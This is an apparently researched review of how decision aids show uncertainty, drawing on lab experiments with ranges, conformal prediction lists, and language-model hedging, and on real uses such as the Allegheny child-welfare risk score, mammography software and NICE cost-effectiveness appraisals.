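Some of the errors may have been disagreements about values. One participant reported looking mainly at cost and quality, whatever importance the shop had given them. Such choices were errors if they differed from the formula's, which is a reasonable way to test whether people follow instructions but not to test their business judgement. People willing to gamble on a high but uncertain score might also sometimes have chosen differently from the formula.

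The ranges could still help someone decide whether to investigate before choosing. In the worked example, A's cost score is 81 with 11% uncertainty and B's is 63 with 16%. If those percentages are the distances to either end of the range, the true scores could be 75 and 70. B would then be the better product, by 75.0 to 74.3 without the discount. A is still the better choice on the information available, but checking the costs first might be worthwhile. Noticing this does not improve a participant's accuracy score.

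#### Recommendations that were always right

Among people who saw ranges, accuracy was 65.6% without a recommendation, 73.6% with the basic one and about 75% with the detailed one. Both improvements were significant. Among people who saw single scores, the published averages imply accuracy of roughly 81% to 83% with or without a recommendation, and the differences were not significant.

The effect of recommendations did not differ significantly between the two charts (p = 0.152), so the experiment leaves open whether recommendations help only when a chart is hard to read.

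The experiment can't show how ranges affect responses to wrong advice either, because the recommendations were right in all 12 choices. Newendorp first tried an aid that was right in 70% of cases, with larger gaps between the products, but testers spotted the bad recommendations so easily that they didn't need the aid. She then narrowed the gap to five points and made every recommendation right, although the training warned that the aid could be wrong. Accuracy in the groups with recommendations therefore equals the rate at which people accepted right advice, and those who saw ranges rejected about a quarter of it.

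The results call for some caution because Newendorp excluded more than half of the 773 people who responded. This removed anyone who left much of the survey unfinished, made any choice in under seven seconds or skipped part of the training, and left 346 people. If a harder chart made more people give up, the remaining groups might not be comparable. It is somewhat reassuring that the groups were similar in size, with 176 people shown single scores and 170 shown ranges.

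#### Naming the source of the uncertainty

The detailed recommendation split the uncertainty into unavailable data, such as market research that nobody had done, and unpredictable data, such as volatile demand. For each choice, participants also said whether the shop should seek more information before deciding.

| | Mostly unavailable data | Mostly unpredictable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chart with single scores | 66% sought more | 56% sought more |
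| Chart with ranges | 73% sought more | 48% sought more |

This is much the same as Straub and colleagues' distinction between reducible uncertainty and randomness. People responded to it sensibly. The effect of the source was significantly larger when the chart also showed ranges (p = 0.012). Only about a fifth of the participants considered themselves knowledgeable about statistics or similar subjects, and the training explained the difference in a single sentence.

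This is probably the most useful result for the designer of a flood aid. A range for the expected saving may leave the owner unsure what to do. The owner would learn more from a note that most of the uncertainty comes from an unmeasured damage figure, which a stocktake could settle.

### Ranges that help people see when to look further

Two experiments at the University of Minnesota tested ranges for this second purpose. In *Visualizing Uncertainty Information in Engineering Design Processes*, Dong (2012) built two versions of a tool for comparing designs. In both, users chose and weighted their own criteria and rated every design. One version took a single value for each rating. In the other, users drew a bar from the lowest plausible value to the highest, and the tool combined the bars into a range for each design's total score. If the ranges of the top designs overlapped, the user didn't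 yet have enough information to identify the best one.

The tools let users adjust a lot, so they don't test the effect of display alone. But users could adjust the ratings and weights in both versions, so comparing the two shows what the ranges added.

In the first experiment, 22 engineering designers compared options from projects they had worked on for at least four weeks, such as a dryer for plant DNA samples. Each used their normal method, then both versions of the tool, with a different part of the project each time. Afterwards they redrew their comparisons as ranges, so that Dong could see which choices had been unclear. The ranges for the top designs overlapped in 37 of the 66 comparisons.

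People need a display of uncertainty to help them distinguish clear choices from unclear ones. Ranges did this for designers, who felt significantly less well informed about the unclear choices than about the clear ones (p = 0.007). When they used single values or their normal method, they felt about equally well informed about both.

The effects on what the designers did next are less certain. Those who used ranges seemed better at choosing which criteria to investigate. The correlation between their interest in a criterion and its contribution to the total uncertainty was 0.475, compared with 0.239 for designers who used single values. Dong gives a p-value of 0.057 for the difference, but the test is one-sided and treats several requests from the same designer as independent. A two-sided test would give about 0.11 even if the requests were independent. A week later, 8 of the 10 more experienced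 designers had followed up on their plans to get information, compared with 5 of the 12 less experienced ones.

In the second experiment, nine teams (33 people in total) worked on their own projects. Five teams used ranges and four used single values. Members of the teams with ranges felt much less well informed (p < 0.001), which was justified because the top designs overlapped in all nine projects. But since no project had a clear choice for comparison, we can't tell whether the ranges helped these teams recognise a real problem or just made them more doubtful. The test also treats each person's answers as independent, although teammates had discussed the same designs.

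Neither experiment measured whether people chose the better design, because these were real projects and nobody knew the right answer. Newendorp could score each choice but not whether it was worth seeking more information. Dong studied how people searched for information but could not score their choices. Together they suggest that ranges are more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for choosing quickly between two options, though an experiment that measured both would test this much better.

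#### Ranges that are too narrow

The designers' ranges were their own judgements, and people often make such ranges too narrow. In *Approaches to Displaying Information to Assist Decisions under Uncertainty*, Kreye, Goh and colleagues (2012) review research on how often the truth falls outside the ranges that people give. The truth should fall outside 90% ranges 10% of the time, but many studies have found that it does so more often. A likely reason is that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it.

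If designers make the same mistake, Dong's tool will show gaps between options whose ranges should overlap. Suppose a designer gives two designs total scores of 70 to 76 and 62 to 68, so the first looks clearly better. If ranges wide enough to reflect the uncertainty would be 66 to 80 and 58 to 72, the second could turn out to be better. The display would then make the designer more confident in a case where it should encourage further investigation.

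Overlap can also be a false alarm when both options depend on the same uncertain quantity, as in the flood-barrier example.

Practice with feedback may help people set better ranges. Kreye and colleagues cite an experiment in which five sessions with immediate feedback reduced the share of outcomes outside people's ranges by 37.5%, and six sessions reduced it by 47.8%. People were still overconfident afterwards. Other studies of training or extra information found no improvement.

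Even when people are given a good range, they may reduce it to one number. Kreye and colleagues showed cost estimators from the aerospace and defence industries a chart of past prices for a raw material and asked them to forecast its price several years ahead. One group saw the lowest, middle and highest forecasts as three lines, another saw them as bars, and a third saw a fan diagram, in which the forecast range widens over time. Participants could answer with a single figure or a range, but tended to simplify the range to a single figure.

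Kreye and colleagues recommended the fan diagram because it prompted 75% of the people who saw it to consider uncertainty. Considering uncertainty does not necessarily improve people's estimates, and these estimates could not be checked against a real outcome because the prices were artificial.

### Lists of possible answers

When the answer is a category instead of a number, an aid can show uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a way to choose these lists so that they contain the right answer as often as the designer wants.

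Suppose an aid examines water damage and gives a probability to each of four causes. The designer wants the aid to list the likely causes, and wants the list to include the true cause at least 90% of the time. The designer has 99 past cases that were not used to train the aid and whose causes are known. For each case, the designer notes the probability the aid gave to the true cause, then sorts the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the ninetieth is 15%, the aid will list every cause to which it gives a probability of at least 15%.

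| | River | Groundwater | Drain | Roof | List shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First new case | 80% | 12% | 6% | 2% | River |
| Second new case | 45% | 35% | 16% | 4% | River, groundwater, drain |

The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any place when all 100 cases are ranked by the probability given to their true cause. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90, where that probability is high enough to put the true cause on the list.

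This guarantee holds even if the aid's own probabilities are poorly calibrated, which is an advantage over showing users those probabilities directly. If the aid is overconfident and often gives the true cause a probability of only 2%, the cut-off will fall and the lists will grow longer.

But the guarantee applies to the average over all cases. Out of 100 cases, the aid might show a single cause in 70 and be right in 66 of them, and show longer lists in the other 30 and include the true cause in 24. The total is 90, as promised, but the longer lists miss the true cause in a fifth of the harder cases. The four wrong single-cause lists are also dangerous, because they look just like the 66 right ones. The guarantee also holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Lists based on riverside warehouses may fail more often at a site with groundwater, and if the designer left groundwater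 out of the possible causes, no list will include it.

A list is less informative for a yes-or-no recommendation, because the only list with more than one answer is "buy or do not buy", which rules nothing out. Suppose the flood aid shows a single answer in 60 of 100 decisions, 50 of them correctly, and shows both answers in the other 40. The lists then include the right answer in 90 decisions. The aid's higher-ranked answer would have been right in 30 of those 40, so users who always followed it would make 80 right decisions. Users who follow the single answers but decide the other 40 themselves, with 70% accuracy, would make 78. They would do better if the display also showed which answer the aid ranked higher, because they could then follow it whenever they had no better information.

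Experiments with lists need to measure reliance a little differently. People over-rely on a list if they choose from it when it lacks the right answer, and under-rely if they look outside it when it contains the right answer. Choosing the wrong item from a list that contains the right answer is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

### Uncertainty in words

Language models can express their uncertainty in words, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "this may be wrong". This feels natural to read, but it helps only if the model uses more cautious words when it is more likely to be wrong, and the reader interprets those words as intended.

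A designer can count correct answers to check whether a model is right more often when it sounds sure. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with "I'm sure" and half with "I think", and gets 85 of the first hundred right and 80 of the second. The wording follows accuracy, but only slightly. People who decide alone whenever they see "I think", and are right 70% of the time, will get ten fewer answers right than if they had accepted the model's answers. If the model had got only 50 of the second hundred right, they would have got 20 more right by deciding alone.

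Kreye and colleagues point out that phrases such as "it is likely that" can be ambiguous. This ambiguity is a problem even for a well-calibrated model. If the model uses "likely" for answers that are right 80% of the time, a reader who takes the word to mean just over 50% may reject too many of them.

Printing a number avoids that ambiguity, but even well-educated adults struggle with simple questions about probability, as Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022) note in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*. Labels such as "low uncertainty" can mislead people too. Whether the wording is positive or negative also matters, since readers may act differently on "right 80% of the time" and "wrong 20% of the time", although the two mean the same thing.

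A model that adds cautious words to every answer is like an aid that shows "80%" every time. People may accept less of its advice, but they will reject good advice along with bad.

### What users prefer

Fröhlich and colleagues asked ten experts in digital tools for construction to try two versions of a planning tool on a renovation project. The experts said they needed access to all the information to make their own decisions. Yet indicators of the tool's reliability tended to make them more willing to make preliminary decisions, and they adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability shown. They also considered the tool more useful and more reliable.

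Adjusting to the indicator is the right response if the indicator is accurate, but an inaccurate one leads people to rely on the tool when they shouldn't, and they may like the display just as much. The study had only ten participants, and all of them were using the tool for the first time, so they had little chance to learn whether the indicators were accurate.

In the other experiments, too, people's opinions of a display were a poor guide to how much it helped them. All 22 of Dong's designers preferred the tool with ranges, and the teams who used it liked it more than other teams liked the single-value version, despite reporting a higher workload. It is unknown whether any of them chose better designs. Newendorp's participants trusted the detailed recommendations significantly more than the basic ones, but were almost equally accurate with both (79.0% and 78.3%).

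The experts' wish for all the information also conflicts with Newendorp's finding that people chose less accurately when the chart showed more. Fröhlich and colleagues recommend showing reliability at several levels of detail, for instance with a traffic light and an explanation of the reasons for its colour. An owner in a hurry could then read only the light, and one with more time could learn from the explanation that the damage figure was only a guess.

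## Evidence from decision aids in real use

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, with no ranges, explanations or sliders. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, which gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare chance to study how professionals respond to faulty advice in real cases.

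### A risk score with faulty inputs

The program used county records to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the program flagged the call for "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override the flag. Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, including for families' past contact with child-welfare services. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but the program flagged some calls it shouldn't have and failed to flag others it should have.

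Screeners sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were somewhat more willing to overrule wrong flags, but still followed most of them. The flags may not have caused all of these decisions, because screeners sent about 45% of calls overall for investigation and would probably have investigated some of the wrongly flagged families anyway. A call that should have scored 17 may also be nearly as worrying as one that should have scored 18.

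The screeners did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were about equally likely to choose a call that should have had a flag, whatever score they saw.

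Some of this success may come from how De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the wrong scores. They recalculated each score later, when the records sometimes contained new information, such as a different person identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation had uncovered that information, the original score would look too low and the screener would look perceptive. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

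The screeners couldn't see or change the program's inputs, but they could listen to the caller and open the county's records, which contained the correct figures. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe both the additional information and this experience helped, and they wonder whether screeners who have always had the score would do as well.

They are also unsure whether displaying the inputs would have helped. A screener who saw "previous referrals: 0" for a family they knew well might have spotted the fault at once, or might have trusted the summary and not opened the original records. With a slider, the screener could have replaced the zero and seen a new score. The experiments on probing did not include ordinary input errors like this one.

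The aid seems to have been useful despite the fault. Screeners investigated about the same share of calls as before, but social workers found no need for services in 56% of investigations, down from 63%. There was no comparison with a similar county without the program, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

### Software that reads medical images

For decades, radiologists have used software to check mammograms. The software typically marks regions of the image that may contain cancer, although *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* notes that the display and the guidelines for using it vary. Radiologists can examine a marked region, but this kind of display doesn't let them change any assumptions.

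The older computer-aided detection software for mammography had a disappointing record. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software. Radiologists at those seven raised more false alarms and ordered about a fifth more biopsies, without clearly finding more cancers. In a larger comparison, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no improvement in accuracy.

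The averages may conceal opposite effects on different people. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an earlier reading experiment. The software seemed to help the less skilled readers detect easier cancers, but the most skilled readers missed more of the difficult ones when they used it.

Newer AI has done better. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, studied more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, without recalling more women for further tests. But the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups of women. The program displayed a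 warning if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. This resembles the flight-planning team's suggestion that a computer should criticise people's plans after they have made them.

Results like these don't show how people decide when to believe the software. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) observed in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that many researchers had measured the accuracy of computer-aided detection, but few had studied how clinics use it.

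*Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* describes a tuberculosis programme in Manila where software gave each chest X-ray a score and a heat map of suspicious areas. In interviews, staff said that they examined a patient more thoroughly when they disagreed with the software, and felt more confident when they agreed with it. The extra examination is sensible, but the added confidence is justified only if the software and the clinician tend to make different mistakes, and the interviews can't show whether they do.

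### Cost-effectiveness models in the National Health Service

Sensitivity analysis is compulsory when the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on whether to pay for a treatment. A model estimates how much more the treatment costs than the alternative for each quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted by its quality) it adds. A committee compares this figure with a limit, such as £20,000 or £30,000, and makes a recommendation. The model is the decision aid, and the committee members are its users. They mostly read analyses prepared by specialists, but they can ask for new ones.

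NICE's current manual requires several kinds of analysis:

- Analysts must rerun the model under other plausible structural assumptions, for example about whether a drug's benefit continues after patients stop taking it.
- If it isn't clear which data are best, they must repeat the analysis with other sources.
- They must give uncertain inputs probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The committee's preferred estimate should come from this simulation where possible, unless the model is linear.
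- If they report a switching value, they must show the plausible range beside it, even if the switching value itself is implausible.

According to the manual, even implausible scenarios can be useful. If a procedure's cost is uncertain, analysts can assume first that it is free and then that it is extremely expensive. If the conclusion is the same in both cases, the committee can move on to other questions.

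The model should also estimate the probability that the committee would decide differently if it knew the true cost-effectiveness. This probability is useful, but it doesn't show how large the loss from a wrong decision would be, a weakness Felli and Hazen found in older measures.

#### How well analysts do this

Briggs (1995) observed that most economic evaluations relied largely on estimates from the literature or from experts, which come without a built-in measure of how much they might vary. Analysts who use such estimates have to choose which ranges to test, so the quality of a sensitivity analysis depends on how well they choose.

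Andronis, Barton and Bryan (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation*, examined the reports that independent academic teams had written for 15 recent NICE appraisals. All 15 varied inputs one at a time and 13 included a Monte Carlo analysis, but the details were often weak:

| Feature | Number of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Gave no clear basis for some of the ranges used for costs | 8 of 15 |
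| Changed some costs by an arbitrary percentage | 7 of 15 |
| Varied several inputs together by hand | 3 of 15 |
| Clearly explained the choice of probability distributions | 1 of 13 |
| Allowed for inputs that tend to change together | 1 of 13 |
| Calculated the value of further information | 2 of 15 |

These faults matter because a committee can't judge whether a result is robust without knowing why the teams chose their ranges. Many teams may have chosen sensible ranges but not explained them. Andronis and colleagues had only the written reports, not the models, so they couldn't check whether better analysis would have changed any result.

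A realistic model can also be too slow for good uncertainty analysis. Python Health Data Science's *Probabilistic analysis* describes an appraisal model that followed patients through a full sequence of treatments. A Monte Carlo analysis took so long to run that the main results came from fixed inputs. The assessors thought representing the full sequence mattered more than measuring the uncertainty in every input. Anyone adding sliders to a detailed model faces the same problem, since users won't try many settings if each one takes an hour to run.

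#### Did the analyses change decisions?

In some appraisals they appear to have done so. Andronis and colleagues read the committee's stated reasons in all 15 and found that in nine it had looked for groups of patients for whom the treatment was better or worse value. Inhaled insulin was poor value for most people with diabetes. But one analysis showed that it would cost less than £25,000 per quality-adjusted life-year if it raised a patient's quality of life by 0.04, on a scale where full health is 1. The committee thought a gain of this size was likely for people who had a severe, persistent fear of injections and those who had run out of suitable places to inject. It concluded that inhaled insulin could be cost-effective for them.

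The committee used the 0.04 much as an owner would use a switching value for flood damage.

Committee members also added factors that the model had left out. In an appraisal of four drugs for Alzheimer's disease, they heard from clinicians and patient representatives and asked for a revised model. The new versions included a small benefit to carers and an effect on behavioural symptoms:

| Version of the model | Cost per quality-adjusted life-year |
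| --- | --- |
| With a benefit to carers | £36,000 to £50,000 |
| With an effect on behavioural symptoms as well | £31,000 to £43,000 |
| Moderate disease only, with a benefit to carers | £23,000 to £35,000 |
| Mild disease only, with a benefit to carers | £56,000 to £72,000 |

NICE then rejected three of the drugs for people with mild disease. The committee could include carers because it knew whom to ask and could order a new version of the model; no slider in the original could have added them.

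At other times, the committee chose not to distinguish between groups of patients because of the analyses. For example, a brain-cancer drug looked much better value for patients in better general health, but the ranges of estimates for the two groups overlapped, so the committee decided not to treat them differently.

The published reasons may not match what persuaded the members. NICE staff write the documents after the discussion, and a sensitivity analysis can provide a respectable justification for a decision members had already made. Andronis and colleagues treat the published reasons with care and also draw on interviews with 28 committee members from another project, carried out in 2003 and 2004.

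Some members said the analyses helped them find the few assumptions worth arguing about. One recalled a treatment that cost about £10,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, where changing a quality-of-life figure from 0.75 to 0.33 made little difference to whether it was worth funding. But 17 of the 28 interviewees did not mention uncertainty or sensitivity analysis, and six of the 11 who did were methodologists, such as health economists and statisticians. The interviews covered economic analysis in general, so the 17 may still have been interested in these analyses, but specialists probably got the most from them.

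Even specialists had trouble with one common chart, the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. It shows how likely a treatment is to be good value at each price the health service might pay for a quality-adjusted life-year. One member said that people who understood the curves still didn't know how to use them, because nobody had agreed how high the probability should be.

#### Does uncertainty justify saying no?

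In two of the 15 appraisals, the committee gave uncertainty as a reason for rejecting a treatment. One member explained the attraction of a safer choice with an example in which the limit is £30,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. One treatment costs £28,000 on average, but the true figure could be anywhere from £12,000 to £60,000. Another costs £31,000, almost certainly within a range of £28,000 to £33,000. The member thought the second might be the less risky purchase.

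The usual economic argument is that a health service that buys many treatments should judge each one by its average estimated value. Some will turn out worse than expected and others better, so rejecting every uncertain treatment that looks good value on average will leave patients in worse health overall. On that view, showing the committee a wide range of estimates can lead it to reject good advice.

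Andronis and colleagues give two reasons why a refusal may still be right. Once doctors use a treatment routinely, withdrawing it is hard, and recruiting patients for a trial that would settle the question may be hard too. Both reasons apply only if more research could reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost, because otherwise waiting gains nothing.

### A drug company that wanted to run the model

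The Alzheimer's appraisal also led to a legal dispute over access to the model. NICE had given Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, a read-only copy. Eisai wanted a version it could run with different inputs and assumptions to test the model's reliability, according to Legal Action Group's summary of the case. It argued that without one it couldn't carry out sensitivity analyses or check the model's accuracy, according to Casemine. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release the working model.

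After NICE released the model for comment in November 2008, it corrected some technical inaccuracies but kept its guidance, according to BioCentury's *Aricept donepezil regulatory update* (2009). Pharmafile's *NICE defies pressure and keeps restrictions on Alzheimer's* reports that NICE's chief executive described the changes as minor. In *Eisai Corporation of North America and Pfizer Inc. Decide not to Appeal*, the companies selling the drug called the errors significant. Both descriptions could be fair, since a serious error in a model need not move the result across the limit.

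NICE did change its position in a later review, for which a group called PenTAG built a new model. Eisai and its partner Pfizer objected that the model predicted when patients would need residential care only from their condition at the start of treatment, and ignored later changes. PenTAG admitted that it had incorrectly modelled the drugs' effects on survival and on when patients would need residential care. When it corrected the model, all the drugs became substantially better value. NICE then reversed its restriction on treating mild disease, and Scrip's *NICE U-turn on Alzheimer's guidance* attributes the reversal to some new evidence and the new model.

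Eisai and Pfizer's objection was about how the model worked. A specialist could have raised it after reading a written description, so it is weak evidence for the value of a working model. It does show that people with a strong interest in the result can find errors that the model's builders missed.

But such people have little reason to report errors that favour them. NICE's process partly deals with this by having the other side's work examined too. The assessors asked the NICE Decision Support Unit to check the companies' model for mistakes and to run further sensitivity analyses wherever they doubted its approach. An owner who tests a flood-barrier program alone has no opponent to try the settings they would rather not change.

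### Charity models that anyone can change

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, publishes its cost-effectiveness models as spreadsheets. Anyone can copy one and change its assumptions, including value judgements such as how much preventing a death is worth compared with raising a poor family's income. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offers an online model that compares projects to help people, help animals or prevent global catastrophes. Users enter their own assumptions and the program runs a new simulation.

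In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, another research group, examined GiveWell's model of treating children for parasitic worms. The model assumed that treatment would raise their adult incomes by the same proportion throughout their working lives, but the institute argued that the data suggested the benefit shrank over time. GiveWell agreed that the criticism was important and expected it to change some of its funding recommendations, at least slightly. As in the Alzheimer's appraisals, the critics questioned the form of the model as well as the numbers in it.

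It is much harder to tell whether adjustable models help ordinary donors. A donor who gives more weight to preventing deaths may get a different recommendation, but nobody could mark either the old weight or the new one as wrong. Counting how often people change the settings wouldn't help either, because a donor might be testing an assumption or just looking for a result that favours a charity they already like.

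### Comparing real use with the experiments

The screeners in Allegheny County coped much better with scores that were too low than the students did when the cockpit monitor failed to alert them. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. The students had to notice problems without a prompt while they were busy with a joystick, whereas the screeners had to make a decision about every call.

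The screeners' 57% for wrong flags is harder to compare with the 65% of wrong instructions that the students followed. A wrong instruction in the simulator contradicted gauges that were always accurate, whereas a wrongly flagged family might still have needed a visit.

The committee members' praise for sensitivity analysis deserves some of the same caution as the factory managers' praise for their what-if tool. NICE's documents are better evidence than praise alone, because they identify particular analyses and the recommendations that followed from them. But no second committee considered inhaled insulin without the quality-of-life analysis, so we don't know whether one would have reached the same conclusion from the clinicians' testimony. We also can't observe what would have happened to the same patients under the opposite decision.

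In these cases, users could also have the model itself changed, which the laboratory studies of probing largely did not allow. The Alzheimer's model was extended to include carers because a committee asked for them, and the criticism of the deworming model came from a group with the time and skill to rework it. These users were specialists, or could call on specialists, and they spent weeks or months on a single decision, so their success is weak evidence of what a warehouse owner could do with three sliders in an afternoon.

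A public agency could learn more by introducing probing gradually. Allegheny County, for example, could let a randomly chosen half of its screeners see and correct the inputs to each score while the other half saw only the score. Reviewers who hadn't seen any scores would have to judge a sample of calls from both groups. The sample would have to include calls that the screeners had decided not to investigate, because otherwise the county would learn about unnecessary visits but not about the children it had missed.
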